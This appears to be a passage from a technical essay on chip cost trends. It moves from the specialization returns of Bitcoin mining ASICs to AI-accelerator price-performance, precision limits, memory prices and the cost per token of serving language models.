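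One study of mining chips compared hashes per second per square millimetre of chip, since machines contain different numbers of chips. Between the 130 nm chips of late 2012 and the 16 nm chips of 2016, this measure rose 510-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a specialization return of about 1.7. On a log scale, better transistors account for 92 percent of the improvement. The specialization return did not improve in the last two years of the period. In another comparison from the same study, the total improvement across ASICs is almost 600-fold and the specialization return is about 2, so better transistors still account for most of the gain.

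The best mining ASICs delivered about 600,000 times as much performance per square millimetre as a CPU, the AMD Athlon 64. Performance varied 600-fold among ASICs, so even the weakest ASIC was about 1,000 times better than the CPU. Since the first ASICs used old process nodes, nearly all of that 1,000-fold gain must have come from removing everything in a general-purpose processor that SHA-256 does not need, which a designer can do only once.

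The specialization return for energy efficiency was less steady. It rose among the 130 and 110 nm chips, dropped sharply when manufacturers jumped from 110 to 28 nm within 15 months, and recovered among the 28 and 16 nm chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the drop to the industry changing nodes faster than designers could adapt. Bitcoin Wiki's list fits this explanation. Bitmain released three successive 28 nm chips between April 2014 and August 2015, and by the third its engineers had laid out the whole circuit by hand.

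After that, designers had few improvements left to find. In a post for the computer-architecture group SIGARCH, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call mining a confined domain, meaning that its fixed, simple calculation leaves few ways to arrange the hardware. The main exception they name is ASICBoost, which reuses work between tries and gave a one-time improvement of 20 percent.

The 307 is a rough estimate from a model that Fuchs and Wentzlaff calibrated on CPUs and GPUs. Those chips devote much of their area to memory and control, while a mining chip is mostly thousands of copies of the same circuit. The method also attributes any gain from running more circuits in parallel to transistors, even though keeping a much larger chip busy takes design work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that just holding the return constant on a bigger chip is hard. A moderately different model could raise the 1.7 to 3,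 but the conclusion would still hold because both are far smaller than 510.

### Games, video and neural networks

Mining might be a special case, but the study also covers other kinds of chip. In ASICs that decode video, throughput rose up to 64-fold, but the best performers had a specialization return below 1. They had far more transistors than the oldest chip, in one case about 36 times as many, and used them less effectively.

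The GPU results are closer to the AI case because GPUs are flexible chips with large software ecosystems. Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected frame rates for 24 video games, each tested on more than 20 GPUs. Frame rates rose roughly four- to sixfold over six years. For the five games they show in detail, the specialization return ended between 0.95 and 1.44. Across whole GPU designs from 65 nm to 16 nm, frame rates rose by a factor of 13 to 16, and the return by a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. As in mining, the first design on a new node usually had a lower return than the mature design it replaced, and later designs on the same node recovered the difference.

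Neural networks behaved differently from mining in tests by research teams that programmed FPGAs to run two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Nearly all the chips used 28 or 20 nm technology, so the transistors changed little. Throughput still rose about 24-fold for AlexNet and 9-fold for VGG-16, and the specialization return improved by up to a factor of 6. Some of that improvement came from better mathematics. For example, one team used the Winograd transform, which reorganizes the calculation to need fewer multiplications. Miners have no equivalent freedom, because a hash is useless if any step is skipped.

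The fastest designs, however, were faster because they used more of the FPGA, and their specialization return was no better than that of slower designs. VGG-16 also gained much less than AlexNet, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute to VGG-16's size. It has three times as much data and needs about 20 times as many operations per image, which strained the chips. Today's language models are far larger than either. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured, though they had only four years of data and called this case harder to predict than graphics.

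AI has also had a jump to ASICs. Google found that its TPU made neural networks 80 times as energy-efficient as they were on CPUs. Part of the saving came from replacing high-precision arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which neural networks tolerate but SHA-256 would not. A cost curve that begins with CPUs includes that jump, so extending the curve assumes another one every few years. Companies now sell chips built only for inference, and extrapolating from any jump they bring calls for the same caution.

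### The wall arrived late

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also made a forecast that can now be checked. They expected transistors to stop improving at 5 nm and estimated the best that each kind of chip could reach there. For mining ASICs, they estimated 24.4 to 82.1 billion hashes per joule, or 41 to 12 J/TH. The 41 J/TH estimate comes from a curve with diminishing returns, which they thought generally described energy efficiency better, and the 12 J/TH estimate comes from a straight line.

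Fifteen months after the paper appeared, Bitmain's S19 Pro, built on 7 nm technology, was well below the first figure. The S23 is below even the second. One reason is that the forecast treated 5 nm as the last node, but mining chips had moved to 3 nm by 2024. That can't explain the S19 Pro, which did better at 7 nm than the curve allowed at 5 nm. The comparison also slightly understates how far the chips beat the forecast, because the machines' ratings include fans and power supplies while the forecast covers only the chip.

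The trend line from 2020 was too optimistic by a factor of two, and the prediction of a wall was too pessimistic. A forecast of 5 to 41 J/TH would have been right, but too wide to be of much use.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Joules per terahash measures only energy, which is part of the cost of a hash. Miners told Cambridge Judge Business School that electricity, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour, makes up more than 80 percent of their cash operating costs, which exclude the machine itself. The bottom row below gives a rough total cost for the S9, which launched at $2,100 for 14 TH/s, and the S23, listed at $9,106 for 318 TH/s. It spreads the purchase price over five years, a common accounting life among mining companies, and adds electricity at $45 per megawatt-hour.

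| | Antminer S9 (2016) | Antminer S23 (2026) | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per terahash | 98 J | 11.0 J | 20% |
| Purchase price per TH/s | $150 | $29 | 16% |
| Yearly cost per TH/s | $69 | $10 | 18% |

The purchase price rose from 44 percent of the total cost in 2016 to 57 percent in 2026. Even in mining, where electricity is a major cost, gains in energy efficiency overstate the fall in total cost. The gap could be much larger for AI chips, since electricity was only about a tenth of the hourly cost of the A800 GPU that Zhuang and colleagues analysed.

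Those purchase prices are unreliable guides to technological progress. A mining machine's price depends on what the machine can earn, so it follows the price of bitcoin. Vipera warns customers that prices may change several times within a short period. 吴说 (2026) reported that Yang Zuoxing, the founder of the machine maker MicroBT, had described a collapse in gross margins on mining hardware. Falling margins can lower prices without any improvement in the chips. AI chips also have high margins, so a curve fitted to their prices would mix changes in margins with improvements in technology.

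A second difference is that adding computing power to Bitcoin mining doesn't produce more bitcoins, because the software regularly adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to keep new blocks arriving at a steady pace. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that total computing power rose 455 percent from the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, from 143 to 796 million terahashes a second. Electricity use rose 111 percent, because hardware became more efficient, and the efficiency gains went into solving a harder puzzle. Cheaper AI inference, by contrast, gives users more tokens that are useful to them. Mining is therefore good evidence about chips, but not about how much more AI people will use when it gets cheaper.

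The difficulty adjustment also pushes old machines out. A machine is worth running only while its revenue covers its electricity, and revenue per terahash falls as rivals install better hardware, so the least efficient machines become unprofitable first. At the prices on one of Hashrate Index's pages, an S9 earns $0.35 a day and uses $1.62 of electricity. Old machines can become profitable again when bitcoin's price rises. Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* quotes Neumüller, who runs the Cambridge index, recalling that the Antminer S5, two generations older than the S9, was still profitable in the 2021 boom. Difficulty can also fall. By late July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), it was 19.9 percent below its November 2025 peak as miners shut machines down and turned their power capacity over to AI data centres.

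Old machines also stay in service for years, so average efficiency lags well behind the best available. In June 2024, miners in the Cambridge Judge Business School survey averaged 28.2 J/TH, about what the S19 Pro had offered four years earlier, while Bitmain was already selling a machine rated at 16 J/TH. AI operators run mixed fleets too, so a forecast based on the newest chip will predict cost declines before they reach the average token.

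The largest difference between mining and AI is that the mining calculation, SHA-256, never changes. A mining chip can become uneconomic, but no new algorithm will make its circuits useless. AI developers change their calculation every year or two, with new model structures and lower-precision arithmetic, and each change creates new ways to improve chip design. That is a reason to expect design gains to continue for longer in AI chips than they did in mining chips. The changes also make narrow designs riskier, because a chip that closely fits this year's models may run next year's badly.

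## Computing power per dollar across GPU and accelerator generations

Price-performance, the peak computing power that a dollar buys, is the closest measure AI chips have to the terahash, though it is less clear-cut. Estimates of its growth range from about 25 to about 50 percent a year, mainly because researchers count different chips and different kinds of arithmetic.

### Four ways of counting

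For several years the usual reference for GPU price-performance was a 2022 study by Epoch AI. It merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers calculated price-performance by dividing each GPU's peak rate of 32-bit operations by its price, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms over time. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is growth of about 33 percent a year.

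For the 26 models on the list commonly used in machine-learning research, computing power per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, but the interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years is too wide to show a difference from the full list. The researchers also suspected that AI labs had moved to better GPUs over time, which would shorten the doubling time even if hardware weren't improving any faster. They settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything under two years implausible.

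A later Epoch AI series includes the cost of the server around the chip. It divides the launch price of a DGX, NVIDIA's ready-built eight-GPU server, by eight and adjusts for inflation. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report that Epoch AI's 2023 and 2024 hardware studies found computing power per dollar growing 30 percent a year. They object that those studies gave too much weight to rarely used chips, and they count only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 102 models. They could find launch prices for only about two thirds of these. By their figures, 32-bit operations per dollar grew 31 percent a year and 16-bit operations per dollar grew 41 percent.

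In August 2026 Somala published a series for Epoch AI that starts from purchases instead of product launches. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = total peak performance of all AI chips sold ÷ total spent on them

According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar grew 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips and weights each by its share of spending. Performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision shows no gain on this measure.

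| Count | Chips | Period | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 study | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 33% (32-bit) |
| Epoch AI, later hardware studies | about 170 AI chips and GPUs | to 2024 | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% (32-bit), 41% (16-bit) |
| Epoch AI, weighted by spending | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% |

### Progress came in steps

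The 49 percent is an average over a very uneven period. The table below combines the rows that Epoch AI publishes for each chip. A value of 1.00 is the computing power per dollar of an H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell chips | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
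| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, computing power per dollar grew about 6 percent a year. It roughly doubled within a year after NVIDIA's Blackwell generation arrived. The best-selling early Blackwell product, the GB200, cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 and had 2.5 times the peak performance.

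Nearly all the growth came from buyers moving from one generation to the next. The GB200's own computing power per dollar, for example, rose only from 1.72 to 1.76 in its first year, and only because Epoch AI holds its price fixed while adjusting for inflation. Buyers had mostly finished moving by the end of 2025, and the average rose only 2 percent in the last quarter.

The method of averaging also matters more because the record is uneven. Epoch AI gets 49 percent by fitting a line through all 12 quarters. The random walk that Farmer and Lafond recommend uses only the first and last values and gives 40 percent. The first quarter was unusually good because nearly a third of its small total went to a group of cheaper chips, including Google's.

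### A forecast made in mid-2024

Suppose an analyst had these figures through the second quarter of 2024 and wanted to forecast the last quarter of 2025, 18 months ahead.

| Basis of the forecast | Yearly growth | Forecast | Actual (2.32) ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous 18 months | 6% | 1.06 | 2.2 |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 1.49 | 1.6 |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 40% | 1.61 | 1.4 |

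The most recent data gave the worst forecast because they covered a period when performance per dollar improved little between larger gains. For mining chips, the longer record had given the worse forecast because it included a one-time catch-up in manufacturing. The 18 months before mid-2024 included only the later part of the move from NVIDIA's older A100 to the H100. The A100's share of spending fell from a fifth at the start of 2023 to about 1 percent at the end of that year, but the H100 offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar, so the switch hardly moved the average. An analyst could learn little from this period about how much the next generation would improve performance per dollar.

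The long trend's forecast was still too low by a factor of 1.6. With the noise typical of transistors, the random-walk formula gives a one-standard-deviation factor of about 1.4 over this horizon, so a miss of this size is not unusual. The same growth rate of 33 percent a year, applied from the start of 2023 so that the period covers a whole step, would have forecast 1.99 for the end of 2025, which is 14 percent below the outcome.

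The analyst could also have used announced products, which are probably a better guide than any fitted trend for a horizon of a year or two. Trends become useful beyond the period the announcements cover. NVIDIA had announced the Blackwell B200 in March 2024 with 2.25 times the H100's 8-bit speed, and its chief executive had named a price of $30,000 to $40,000. With the H100 at about $28,000, that implied 1.6 to 2.1 times the performance per dollar as soon as buyers switched. In January 2025, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still gave the old trend's doubling time of 2.5 years, although Blackwell chips took 47 percent of spending that quarter.

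This whole exercise relies on quarterly figures that nobody had in mid-2024. Epoch AI reconstructed them later from company revenue, press reports and analysts' price estimates. Most sales estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

### An experience curve for AI chips

The same table can be used to fit Wright's law, with cumulative spending as the measure of experience. Cumulative spending is $39 billion by the end of 2023 and $355 billion by the end of 2025. Regressing the log of price-performance on the log of cumulative spending gives a learning rate of 14 percent.

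That figure is too low because the total leaves out what buyers spent before 2023. This makes cumulative spending appear to grow tenfold during 2023, from $3.8 billion to $39 billion, while price-performance did not change.

Any figure for the missing spending before 2023 is a guess. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA's revenue from computing hardware was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, which is a reasonable lower bound because it covers only one company for one year. Spending grew about 2.2-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Lafond and colleagues' correction, applied with that growth rate, gives $31 billion before 2023. An analyst who believes that AI chips also benefited from two decades of gaming GPUs might add $100 billion, a round number chosen here only to show the effect.

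The last two columns of the next table apply each learning rate to 2026, one assuming that buyers keep spending at the pace of late 2025 and the other that yearly spending doubles to $392 billion.

| Spending assumed before 2023 | Learning rate | Growth in 2026, steady spending | Growth in 2026, doubled spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| $11 billion | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| $31 billion | 26% | 23% | 35% |
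| $100 billion | 39% | 36% | 56% |

A simple time trend would give 49 percent in both cases. Forecasts for a single year therefore range from 12 to 56 percent, and they depend most on the value chosen for a number that nobody recorded.

The time trend also fits the data slightly better. A straight line in time accounts for 86 percent of the variation in price-performance, compared with 63 percent for the uncorrected experience curve and 81 percent for the one with $31 billion added. With only twelve points and one large step, I would not rely on that comparison. The order of events is better evidence. When NVIDIA announced Blackwell, buyers had spent about $61 billion of the $355 billion, so experience from most of those sales can't have shaped the chip that produced most of the improvement. Research funding raised in expectation of sales is a more plausible cause, as Sinclair, Klepper and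 Cohen argued for the chemical company.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

On paper, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 offer more computing power per dollar than NVIDIA's H100 and GB200. Epoch AI rates the TPU v6e at 5.9 and Trainium2 at 4.4 on a scale where the H100 is 1.00 and the GB200 is 1.76.

Most of this lead comes from how Epoch AI prices the chips. NVIDIA sells to outside customers, so its price includes its own profit. Google and Amazon have mainly built chips for their own data centres, and Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $4,000 for a Trainium2. An outside buyer would probably pay more. Estimated manufacturing costs, roughly $6,400 for a B200 and $1,750 for a TPU v6e, allow a like-for-like comparison. On that basis, the TPU has about 1.5 times as much peak performance per dollar, compared with more than three times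 at the prices in the table.

The trend within one company's chips is more reliable than the comparison between companies because the pricing method stays the same. The table below uses Epoch AI's median price estimates and peak 16-bit rates, except for the v7, whose rate is for 8-bit operations.

| TPU | Previewed | Price to Google | Peak, relative to H100 | Per dollar, relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
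| v4 | May 2022 | $3,400 | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| v5e | August 2023 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| v5p | December 2023 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| v6e | October 2024 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 5.9 |
| v7 | November 2025 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

Google's chips also improved in steps. Computing power per dollar stayed about the same for three chips in a row, nearly tripled with the v6e, then fell slightly with the v7. Epoch AI estimates the v7's price at $9,800 to $14,700, so the decline is within the error of the estimates. The v7 is also a larger chip, meant for training as well as inference. A line fitted to these five chips would still show a substantial growth rate, but nearly all of it would come from the v6e.

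Amazon's Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, puts a 144-chip Trainium3 system at 362 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about the same as a Blackwell rack with 72 GPUs. Each chip has about 1.3 times the computing power of an H100 and nearly twice that of a Trainium2. Performance per dollar can't be calculated without a price. Google and Amazon may soon provide better figures, because Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers and Amazon has discussed doing the same with Trainium.

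### Lower precision can't continue indefinitely

Much of the headline progress of AI chips came from using less precise arithmetic. A number stored in 32 bits has about seven significant digits and one stored in 16 bits has about three, while an 8-bit format has only 256 possible values. Neural networks still work surprisingly well at lower precision. Halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and it also halves the memory each number needs.

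Chip makers combined smaller number formats with tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI estimates that tensor cores are about 11 times faster with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times faster with 8-bit integers, than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It estimates that these two changes account for about half of the growth in chip performance since they were introduced.

Huang's law, the most famous claim about GPU progress, shows how much lower precision and sparsity can inflate a trend. Named after NVIDIA's chief executive, it holds that AI computing power per chip grew 1,000-fold in eight years. It compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The move from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity accounts for another factor of 2. Sparsity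 is a feature that skips multiplications by zero, and it helps only when at least half of the numbers are zeros. The remaining growth is about 130-fold, and part of it came from the one-time introduction of tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the law's implied growth at 138 percent a year and the best rate in their own data at 73 percent.

NVIDIA's chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits in about a decade. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, so lower precision can add at most another factor of four, and accuracy may suffer well before that. A forecast that extends the total growth of the past decade therefore assumes more halvings than are possible.

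Epoch AI's spending-weighted series multiplies speed by bits so that lower-precision formats don't inflate growth, but this doesn't fully correct for the Blackwell Ultra. That chip runs 4-bit operations about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual 2 times, so it scores 56,000 at 4 bits (14,000 trillion operations times 4) and 36,000 at 8 bits. Epoch AI rates the GB300, the version sold in racks, at about 200 times the P100, or roughly 61,000. The GB300 is about 10 percent faster than the plain chip, so this rating matches only the 4-bit score. Scored at 8 bits, the GB300 would fall from 2.33 to about 1.5 on the H100 scale, below the GB200 it replaced, and growth for the whole series would drop from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The 49 percent figure is right for operators who can run their models in 4 bits without losing quality.

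Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) projected that 8-bit training would become standard only around 2028 and described 4-bit training as still unstable. In inference, however, 8-bit formats are already common.

Another limited source of improvement is the chip area used for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI doesn't. NVIDIA has removed most of the 64-bit circuits from its top chips, whose 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The freed space helped AI performance, but NVIDIA can reclaim it only once.

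### Memory prices and the next generation

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can load data from its memory, has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew about 8 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. Over the same period, 16-bit operations per dollar would grow about 30-fold at their rate of 41 percent a year. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates tokens, a curve fitted to peak operations will overstate what users gain.

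AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Yearly spending on components grew from $22 billion to $52 billion, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Memory also became scarce in 2026. In June, the brokerage Bernstein estimated that the newest type, HBM4, cost about $16.60 per gigabyte and would reach $53 by 2027, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Flash storage already cost more than 11 times its April 2023 low. Component prices have pushed up the cost of computing hardware before, but curves that assume steadily falling costs don't account for a rise of this size.

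NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the successors to Blackwell, are the first AI chips to show the full effect. Bernstein estimated that a rack of 72 has 3.5 times the 8-bit computing power of a Blackwell rack and costs about $9.1 million, including $3.96 million for the GPUs at $55,000 each and $1.09 million for HBM4 at the 2027 price. With its share of the memory, each GPU costs about $70,000. For Blackwell's GB200, Epoch AI's price range, memory included, has a midpoint of about $37,000, and SemiAnalysis's estimates for a rack average about $3.35 million.

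| Comparison | Rubin | GB200 | Gain in peak performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, HBM4 at $16.60 per GB | $60,000 | $37,000 | 2.2× |
| GPU, HBM4 at $53 per GB | $70,000 | $37,000 | 1.9× |
| Whole rack | $9.1 million | $3.35 million | 1.3× |

More expensive HBM alone reduces the gain per GPU by about a seventh. The loss is larger at rack level because racks also contain more, or more expensive, ordinary memory, storage and networking. The rack figures may not cover quite the same equipment. Without the $1.28 million that Bernstein includes for storage, the gain is 1.5-fold. Other estimates of the rack's cost are lower. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports that analysts put a Rubin rack at $6 million to $9 million.

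*Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NVIDIA advertises a much larger improvement, with a cost per token one-tenth of the GB200's. That figure also depends on memory, networking and software, which peak operations don't measure.

Rubin's arrival resembles Blackwell's. *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, from Tom's Hardware, put Rubin's expected share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue at 20 percent in its first quarter of large shipments. Blackwell had the same share of all AI-chip spending in late 2024. By the start of December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

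If Rubin also reaches 79 percent of spending a year later, and its GPUs offer 1.9 times the GB200's value, the average dollar would buy about 1.6 times as much 8-bit computing power in autumn 2027 as at the end of 2025. This growth of a little under 30 percent a year would be close to the rate Epoch AI found in 2022 for the previous 15 years of GPUs and well below the 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

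## From peak computing power to tokens

Growth in peak operations per dollar would carry over to tokens if every generation of chips used the same share of its peak. That share is low and depends on the model, the speed and the software. In November 2025 the blogger ralphmao estimated in *The Next 1000x Cost Saving of LLM* that DeepSeek's serving software used about 35 percent of a chip's peak while processing prompts and about 15 percent while generating answers. ralphmao still rated DeepSeek's software above that of many American providers.

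### Why writing leaves a chip idle

A chip can't do arithmetic on numbers it has not yet loaded from memory. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends a roofline model to find out whether memory or arithmetic is holding a chip back. It compares two limits:

operations per second = the smaller of peak operations per second and (memory speed × operations per byte loaded)

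Each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it passes through. At 8-bit precision a parameter is one byte, so a chip that loads a parameter once and uses it for n tokens performs about 2n operations per byte. Each second, an H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations and load about 3.35 trillion bytes.

| Task | Tokens per load of the weights | Operations per second that memory allows | Share of peak |
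|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for one user | 1 | 6.7 trillion | 0.3% |
| Writing for 50 users at once | 50 | 335 trillion | 17% |
| Reading a 1,000-token prompt | 1,000 | 6,700 trillion | 100% (arithmetic is the limit) |

Memory stops being the limit at about 300 tokens per load. A long prompt easily exceeds that number, but generating output would need about 300 users at once. Real chips perform worse than the table's figures because the stored record of each user's conversation adds to the load and can't be shared with other users.

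Memory limits most of today's workloads, so ralphmao expects better manufacturing and chip design to cut the cost of these workloads by a factor of only 1.25 over three years, on top of a factor of 2 from better memory.

### Faster answers cost more

Adding users to a batch spreads one load of the weights over more tokens. But the chip must also load each user's records, so each step takes longer and every user waits longer for the next token.

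Suppose a server loads 20,000 gigabytes a second and costs $10 an hour (all numbers in this example are invented). In each step, it loads 200 gigabytes of weights plus 1 gigabyte per user, and writes one token for each user. With 20 users, a step takes 220 ÷ 20,000 = 0.011 seconds, so each user receives about 91 tokens a second and the server writes about 1,800. With 200 users, a step takes 0.02 seconds, so each user receives only 50 tokens a second, but the server writes 10,000.

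The table compares it with a newer server that has twice the memory speed, enough memory for all its users and the same hourly cost.

| Tokens per second for each user | Users, old server | Users, new server | Cost per million tokens, old | Cost per million tokens, new | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 600 | $0.28 | $0.09 | 3 |
| 80 | 50 | 300 | $0.69 | $0.12 | 6 |
| 91 | 20 | 240 | $1.53 | $0.13 | 12 |

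Doubling one specification cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 12, depending on the chosen speed per user. The old server can't exceed 100 tokens a second per user, because at that speed loading the weights takes all its time. As the chosen speed approaches that limit, the old server can handle fewer users, so the new server's cost advantage grows. Above the limit, the old server has no cost to compare.

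Measurements of real chips follow the same kind of curve. Chen and colleagues test many settings on each chip and keep those that no other setting beats on both total output and speed per user. The line through the results for these settings is the chip's Pareto frontier. For a GB300 running GLM 5.3, a large open-weight model, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $0.04 per million tokens at 152 tokens a second per user, $0.06 at 213 and $0.18 at 274.

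Sellers also charge more for speed. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 ran about 2.5 times as fast at 6 to 12 times the price. They argue that the company could offer it without new hardware by operating at a different point on the curve.

### Large models and the links between chips

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the operator still has to keep every expert in memory. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a full server of eight H100s holds 640 gigabytes. The model therefore doesn't fit on one H100 server at that precision, and the chips have to pass tokens to one another across a network.

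Patel and colleagues put the network between servers at 50 to 100 gigabytes a second per GPU. NVIDIA's own links inside a server carry 900. These links connect eight GPUs in a server of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack.

Fast links let many chips share one copy of the model. If 32 GPUs hold R1 together, each loads about 21 gigabytes per step. If they instead work as four separate groups of eight, each group needs its own copy, and the chips load four times as much in total. Sharing one copy frees memory bandwidth that can be used to serve more users.

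SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* isolates this effect by comparing the GB300 rack with the B300, a chip of the same Blackwell Ultra generation in an eight-GPU server. At the lowest of three speeds, a million tokens cost $0.052 on the rack and $0.080 on the server. At the middle speed the gap widened, to $0.135 on the rack and $0.366 on the server. At the highest speed the rack's tokens were slightly more expensive, at $0.667 against $0.651. Patel and colleagues explain that fast answers require small batches, which send too few tokens between chips to fill even the slower network.

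At 200 tokens a second per user, racks can cost much more per token than servers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 on a B300 server, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack.

Operators also use the network to run the two phases of a request on separate chips. When the same chips do both, reading new prompts keeps interrupting the writing. Disaggregated serving assigns reading to one pool of chips and writing to another, so the operator can size each pool for the resource that limits it.

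### How InferenceX measures cost

InferenceX runs open-weight models on hundreds of chips and repeats the tests as the software changes. The version that Chen and colleagues launched in October 2025 repeated them every night. Its test client sends three kinds of request: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out, to resemble chat; 1,024 in and 8,192 out, to resemble reasoning; and 8,192 in and 1,024 out, to resemble summarizing. The client raises the number of simultaneous requests step by step to trace the curve.

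Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek's large model because they thought its architecture was the closest to that of OpenAI's leading models at the time. They asked NVIDIA and AMD to submit settings close to those in the vendors' public guides, so the results reflect each vendor's effort as well as its chip.

The prompts are random text, which prevents the chip from reusing work on repeated passages. Real customers' prompts repeat a lot of text, so Patel and colleagues describe the measured costs as an upper limit, but this ignores idle time, which raises costs. They also test each main setting for accuracy, but only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems that most models now solve easily.

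A newer test in the suite, AgentX, replays recorded traffic from coding agents. NVIDIA describes these sessions as long and variable, with contexts that grow as the agent calls tools. The test credits systems for reusing text they have already processed.

SemiAnalysis' main series uses the hourly cost a very large cloud company would pay to own and run each chip. In July 2026 that was $1.17 for the H100, $1.22 for the H200, $1.73 for the B200, $1.86 for the GB200, $2.26 for the B300 and $2.31 for the GB300. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* adds $3.61 for NVIDIA's Rubin and $1.03 for Google's TPU v7.

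### How a ratio of 2.3 becomes 35

According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has 2.33 times the H100's peak performance per dollar. With SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, the ratio is about 1.3, because a GB300 costs about twice as much per hour and has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit performance. Both improvements are far below the reduction of up to 35 times in cost per token that NVIDIA advertises.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* is one of a set of pages that each compare two chips. The next table combines it with the pages for two other chips, the GB200 and B300, and two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss 120B. Each row gives three speeds, in tokens per second per user, and costs per million tokens.

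| Model and request | Newer chip | Speeds | Newer chip's cost | H100's cost | H100 ÷ newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 1k in, 1k out | GB300 rack | 40 / 70 / 99 | $0.08 / $0.18 / $0.29 | $1.19 / $4.20 / $13.92 | 15 / 23 / 49 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8k in, 1k out | GB200 rack | 54 / 77 / 100 | $0.08 / $0.09 / $0.11 | $0.59 / $1.45 / $2.18 | 7 / 16 / 20 |
| DeepSeek R1, 8k in, 1k out | B300 server | 45 / 71 / 97 | $0.10 / $0.16 / $0.32 | $0.44 / $1.16 / $2.11 | 4 / 7 / 6 |
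| Llama 3.3 70B, 1k in, 1k out | B200 server | 53 / 72 / 91 | $0.07 / $0.10 / $0.13 | $0.22 / $0.42 / $1.07 | 3 / 4 / 8 |
| gpt-oss 120B, 1k in, 1k out | GB200 rack | 117 / 166 / 216 | $0.03 / $0.03 / $0.06 | $0.12 / $0.24 / $0.44 | 5 / 8 / 7 |

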